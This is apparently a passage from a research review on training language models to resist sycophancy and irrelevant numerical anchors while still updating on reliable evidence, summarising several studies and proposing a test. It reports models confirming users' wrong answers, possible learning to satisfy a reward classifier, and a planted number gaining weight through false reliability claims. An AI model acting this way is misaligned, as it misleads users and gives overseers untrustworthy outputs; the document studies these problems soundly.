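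Models were first made sycophantic by training on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then tended to confirm wrong answers too. In the consistency training that followed, a clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, while in its copy a user suggested 14 and asked if that was right. This is the nearest published case to training on a numerical anchor, although the number was a user's claim and the test recorded only whether the model agreed with it.

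ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but 7 of 20 runs reduced it, so that increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani explain that the models' clean answers were often already sycophantic, and training reinforced this. That may not fully explain the result, because a plain request for a greatest common divisor contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

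The risk seems smaller for post-trained models, which are the ones people normally use. Averaged across the methods Africa and Mani tried, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without post-training and hardly changed it in the post-trained versions. A numerical estimate could still go wrong in a similar way. If a model gives the roof a 45% chance when 20% would be accurate, consistency training teaches it to answer 45% whatever else the prompt contains. Finding such errors beforehand requires known outcomes, which removes part of the method's advantage.

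### Small models and single letters

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on two small, older models that answered with a letter and no written reasoning. Chua and colleagues designed BCT, and Imran and colleagues designed RMCT, for models that reason before answering, so the comparison may understate how well both methods work. When Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT with reasoning and the original settings, it reduced switches to the cued answer from 65% to 36%, whereas Imran and colleagues' records show a fall to about 14%. Each method also kept its own training settings, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than their shared lack of selectivity.

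Letter answers also hide small effects. A model that no longer changes its letter in response to an irrelevant cue might still shift its numerical estimates, for example from 25% to 28%.

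## Training models that still respond to good evidence

Consistency training made models less likely to follow suggestions, whether right or wrong. Other ways of reducing sycophancy often have the same side effect, so several groups have tried to train models to resist weak evidence while still accepting strong evidence. Almost all of this work uses questions with a single right answer, so a developer who wants better numerical estimates has to adapt it.

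### Models that defer less also update less

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how models respond to users and to more credible sources. They added a sentence to each multiple-choice question, endorsing an answer the model had not chosen. The sentence attributed the answer either to the user ("I believe the answer is ...") or to a trustworthy-sounding source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Half the suggestions would have corrected a mistake by the model, and half would have introduced one. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

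| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the credible source's suggestions. Credibility also made less difference to Opus 5, raising its adoption rate by 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. However, a model that is more certain of its answers has good reason to switch less often, whoever disagrees with it, so we can't conclude from a comparison between models that resisting users causes a model to resist evidence.

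Shapira and colleagues therefore also altered the behaviour of individual models, using system prompts that discouraged sycophancy and, in two small open models, also adjusting internal values. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models adopted fewer suggestions from both the user and the credible source. The two reductions were correlated, at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

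In another experiment, the researchers took the 1,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's billions of parameters that contributed most to its giving in to users, and set them to zero. This reduced the increase in the log-odds of an answer wrongly suggested by a user from 5.59 to 3.63. The effect of a reliable source's correct suggestion fell further, from 6.14 to 2.86, while scores on general tests hardly changed. When the researchers chose the parameters again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Giving in to users and following reliable sources therefore depend on only some of the same parameters, and training may be able to separate the two behaviours.

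Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed a user's false claim. This suggests that they were using the claim as information, not just seeking the user's approval, which would make this kind of sycophancy more like anchoring than its name implies.

### Training on one behaviour at a time

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training targets only one of two behaviours, resisting unsupported pressure or correcting errors when given evidence. They asked four open models a question, then sent a second message. If the first answer was right, the message suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. If the first answer was wrong, the message contained a reference note that supported the right one. In a variant, the user presented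 the same note as their own opinion. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after seeing a note.

The researchers then used preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. One version used only examples of resisting pressure, and another added examples of accepting evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER), facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) and arithmetic problems (AQuA).

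| Questions | Training examples | Gives in to pressure | Corrects after a note | Corrects after a user's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Resisting only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | Resisting only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| AQuA | Resisting only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

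On the true-or-false claims, training the model only to resist pressure reduced its acceptance of good corrections by more percentage points than its acceptance of bad ones. Training it on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting good corrections kept most of the added resistance without making it reject more good corrections, so the trade-off is avoidable. But on the arithmetic problems, which are the closest to numerical estimates, this mixed training made the model give in to pressure more often.

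Training models to resist made them yield less in 12 of 16 cases (four models, each on four sets of questions). In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one measure. Training on both behaviours still improved one measure at the expense of another in 7 of the 16 cases. Some of the losses counted here are very small. In one case, corrections rose by 5.0 points with an ordinary note and fell by 1.2 with a user's note, so the large losses are better evidence of a problem than the number of cases.

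The notes in this test always supported the right answer, so a model that believed anything labelled "reference note" would score perfectly on updating. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence. The test also had no messages that combined pressure with evidence. *BeliefScope* (2026) criticises much of the research on sycophancy for not varying the two independently, which makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed when both are present.

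*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests prompts that combine a user's wrong claim with information that contradicts the model's original answer. Without any training, the model identifies which words are pressure and which are evidence, and a program then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. Compared with the strongest alternative, this method reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 points and raised correct updating on the combined prompts by 5.5 points, averaged over five models.

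### Cues that are right half the time

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Epistemic Independence Training, in which the model chooses between two answers after reading a cue such as "90% of people believe option B is better". The cue is right for half of the questions, so following it does not help the model on average. With four options, a cue that was right half the time would deserve some weight, because a random one would be right only a quarter of the time.

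The method uses reinforcement learning with the following rewards, plus 0.1 for a response in the required format.

| Cue | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.3 |

These rewards favour going slightly against the cue, although Wang and colleagues write that the best strategy is to ignore it. Suppose the model assigns a 55% probability to the option the cue supports. Choosing that option earns an average reward of 0.55 × 1.0 − 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.325. Choosing the other option earns 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 × 0.3, or 0.51. Making the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer the same for both kinds of cue would remove this incentive, but it would also mean rewarding accuracy alone. In the paper's experiments, rewarding accuracy alone gave results no different from the untrained model's, so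 the incentive may be part of why the method works.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on claims about majority opinion, then tested it on subjects not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy.

| Cue in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority opinion, right | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Majority opinion, wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Expert opinion, right | 82.5% | 87.9% |
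| Expert opinion, wrong | 73.1% | 75.6% |

Accuracy rose even without a cue, so part of the improvement with wrong cues came from better answers in general. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong cues is a better measure of the cue's influence. For majority opinions, the gap shrank from 13.7 to 8.6 points. For expert opinions, it grew from 9.4 to 12.3 points, although with 432 test questions that increase could be due to chance.

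Training on right cues as well as wrong ones seems to matter. When the researchers trained the model only on wrong cues, it changed its answer much more often after a right cue, which suggests that it had learned to oppose cues instead of ignoring them.

In a separate test, all the expert opinions were correct. They raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7 points and the trained model's by 13. Wang and colleagues conclude that training does not lead the model to reject legitimate authority. The result supports that conclusion, but it would also occur if training had simply made the model more willing to follow experts.

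Epistemic Independence Training makes one kind of cue uninformative and rewards the model for not relying on it. A developer could use it to reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers, such as one on a ticket, though Wang and colleagues list anchoring among the biases they did not test. It cannot teach a model how much weight to give a surveyor's estimate, because no cue in the training data is informative.

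### Good and bad persuasion

Persuasion-Balanced Training includes cases where the model should change its answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions. A program generated several possible replies at each turn, creating a tree of conversations up to four turns long. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the branches that followed it. Preference training then favoured the reply with the higher score. The training data contained equal numbers of examples where the better reply kept a right answer and examples where it accepted a correction.

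They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer after another speaker disagreed with the current one.

| Training | Current answer right | Current answer wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training only on examples of resistance almost eliminated good corrections and did not help this model keep its right answers, partly because it sometimes stopped answering. Training on examples of both resisting and accepting corrections improved both measures. The message "I don't think so. Are you sure?" alone reduced the untrained model's accuracy from 73% to 40%, but the accuracy of the model trained on both kinds of example stayed at 73%.

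Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a smaller model trained in this way changed its answer. The probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its choice 96% of the time. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. The method therefore seems to work because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. This helps less with estimates than with trivia, because a model that values a house at 500,000 cannot recognise 600,000 as the true price and has to judge how reliable the surveyor who reported it is.

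Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, combined pressure and evidence in the same prompts. Each question came with one of two texts that supported opposite conclusions, and a user insisted on one of those conclusions with varying degrees of authority. Training mainly rewarded the model for responding as it did to the same text without the pressure. When the text contradicted the user, the model therefore had to follow the text despite the pressure. In Gemma 2, on factual questions, a measure of the pressure's effect fell from 0.037 to 0.024, and the difference between responses to opposing texts rose from 0.33 to 0.42. The same automatic classifier supplied the rewards and scored these results, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier.

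### Accepting a claim only when the source is reliable enough

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, object that this kind of training doesn't teach the model which sources to believe. If all the evidence in the data is good, the model can only learn how readily to accept what sources say. To test this, they varied how much the training of Qwen2.5-7B emphasised examples of accepting a source. They then measured how the model responded to a reliable source and to one that was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers.

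| Emphasis on accepting | Accepts the reliable source | Rejects the chance-level source |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |

No setting did well on both, and the untrained model distinguished the sources better than several of the trained ones did.

Yang and Yeung's solution is to state each source's reliability in the training data. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability p, and an independent source that is right with probability r reports the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model's answer is right become

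p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

These odds fall below 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model is 70% confident and the source is right 75% of the time, the odds are 0.70/0.30 × 0.25/0.75, or 0.78. The model's answer then has a 44% chance of being right, so the model should switch. If the model is 80% confident, the same source leaves the odds at 1.33, or a 57% chance, so the model should keep its answer. A model can't learn this rule by memorising which reliabilities to trust, because 75% is high enough in the first case but not in the second.

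The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the correct decision across a range of levels of reliability and confidence. The table shows how often it decided correctly after training.

| Model and test | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 72% |
| Trained, reliability stated as in training | 84% |
| Trained, reliability as a percentage | 81% |
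| Trained, reliability values not used in training | 66% |
| Trained, reliability as a frequency ("about 3 of 4 comparable cases") | 43% |

The same method averaged 87% with Llama-3.1-8B. The result for new reliability values is weaker than it looks. If the test covered every combination of those values and confidence levels equally, a model that never changed its answer would have been right 62.5% of the time.

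The trained model also responded too little to its own confidence. When it was about 60% confident, a source had to be about 75% reliable to change its answer, averaged over three training runs. When it was 90% confident, the source had to be 89% reliable. This threshold rose by 14 points when it should have risen by 30. At 70% confidence, the threshold was probably about 80%, so the model would have wrongly rejected the source in the accept case above.

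A more serious weakness is that the model relied on what a source claimed about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the trained model's decision matched the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. Someone who planted a number in a document could therefore give that number more influence by adding that it came from a highly accurate source. Yang and Yeung suggest including conflicts between audits and claims in the training data.

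### From a switch to a graded estimate

A rule for switching answers is too crude for numerical estimates. The model's answer had a 44% chance of being right in one of the two cases above and a 57% chance in the other, so a model that reports probabilities should give similar figures in both instead of switching its answer in only one. For a valuation, the training target should be the estimate that follows from the rational weight w.

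Suppose the prompt says that similar houses sell for 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50,000. A developer could use the following targets when the prompt also includes the figure 600,000.

| Source of the figure | w | Target estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | 0 | 500,000 |
| Surveyor with a typical error of 100,000 | 0.2 | 520,000 |
| Surveyor with a typical error of 50,000 | 0.5 | 550,000 |
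| Surveyor with a typical error of 25,000 | 0.8 | 580,000 |

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives some reason to expect that such targets would work better than true sale prices. In a flight recommendation task, a model trained to imitate the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner behaved in a nearly Bayesian way, while training on the true answers did not get as close. But when Yang and Yeung trained a model to imitate correct decisions, without showing it worse alternatives, it was right only 50% of the time. Imitation may work better when the targets are graded, or the tasks may differ too much to compare. A developer should probably try both imitation and preference training.

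### An acceptance test for numerical estimates

The test below is based on the evidence from these experiments, but it is not an established standard. The developer runs it before and after training, using new cases like the house above.

| Check | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant anchors | The 90% interval for the anchoring index lies between −0.10 and 0.10 |
| Informative numbers with w of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | The 90% interval for each index lies within 0.10 of w |
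| An irrelevant anchor and an informative number on opposite sides of the baseline | The estimate is close to the one with the informative number alone |
| Questions with known answers and no added number | Accuracy is no worse than before training, within a margin set in advance |
| New positions and wordings | The model passes every check above |

Three values of w are needed because a model could learn to give every surveyor the same weight. This table uses invented figures to show how three trained models might score.

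| Model | Random number | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all added numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Fails |
| Treats all surveyors alike | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fails |
| Weighs each surveyor's accuracy | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 | Passes if the intervals are narrow enough |

The second model's average index for surveyors is 0.50, the same as the average of the three targets, so a test that combined the three would have passed the model.

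A test that requires several results at once also needs more questions. With 50 questions and the variation assumed earlier, a model whose true average index was exactly right would pass each of the four index checks about 90% of the time, but all four only about two-thirds of the time. With 100 questions, it would pass all four about 99% of the time.

The new positions should include the end of the prompt, an earlier turn and a retrieved document, because training on cues at the start of a prompt often failed to protect against later ones. The new wordings should include other ways of stating the same accuracy. For example, "the surveyor's typical error is 50,000" in the training data could become "two out of three of the surveyor's valuations are within 50,000 of the sale price" in the test. The frequency result for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a model could easily fail this check.

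At least one version should contain a source that overstates its own accuracy. For example, a surveyor might claim a typical error of 25,000 while the insurer's records of past valuations show 100,000. The index should then be much closer to 0.2 than to 0.8.
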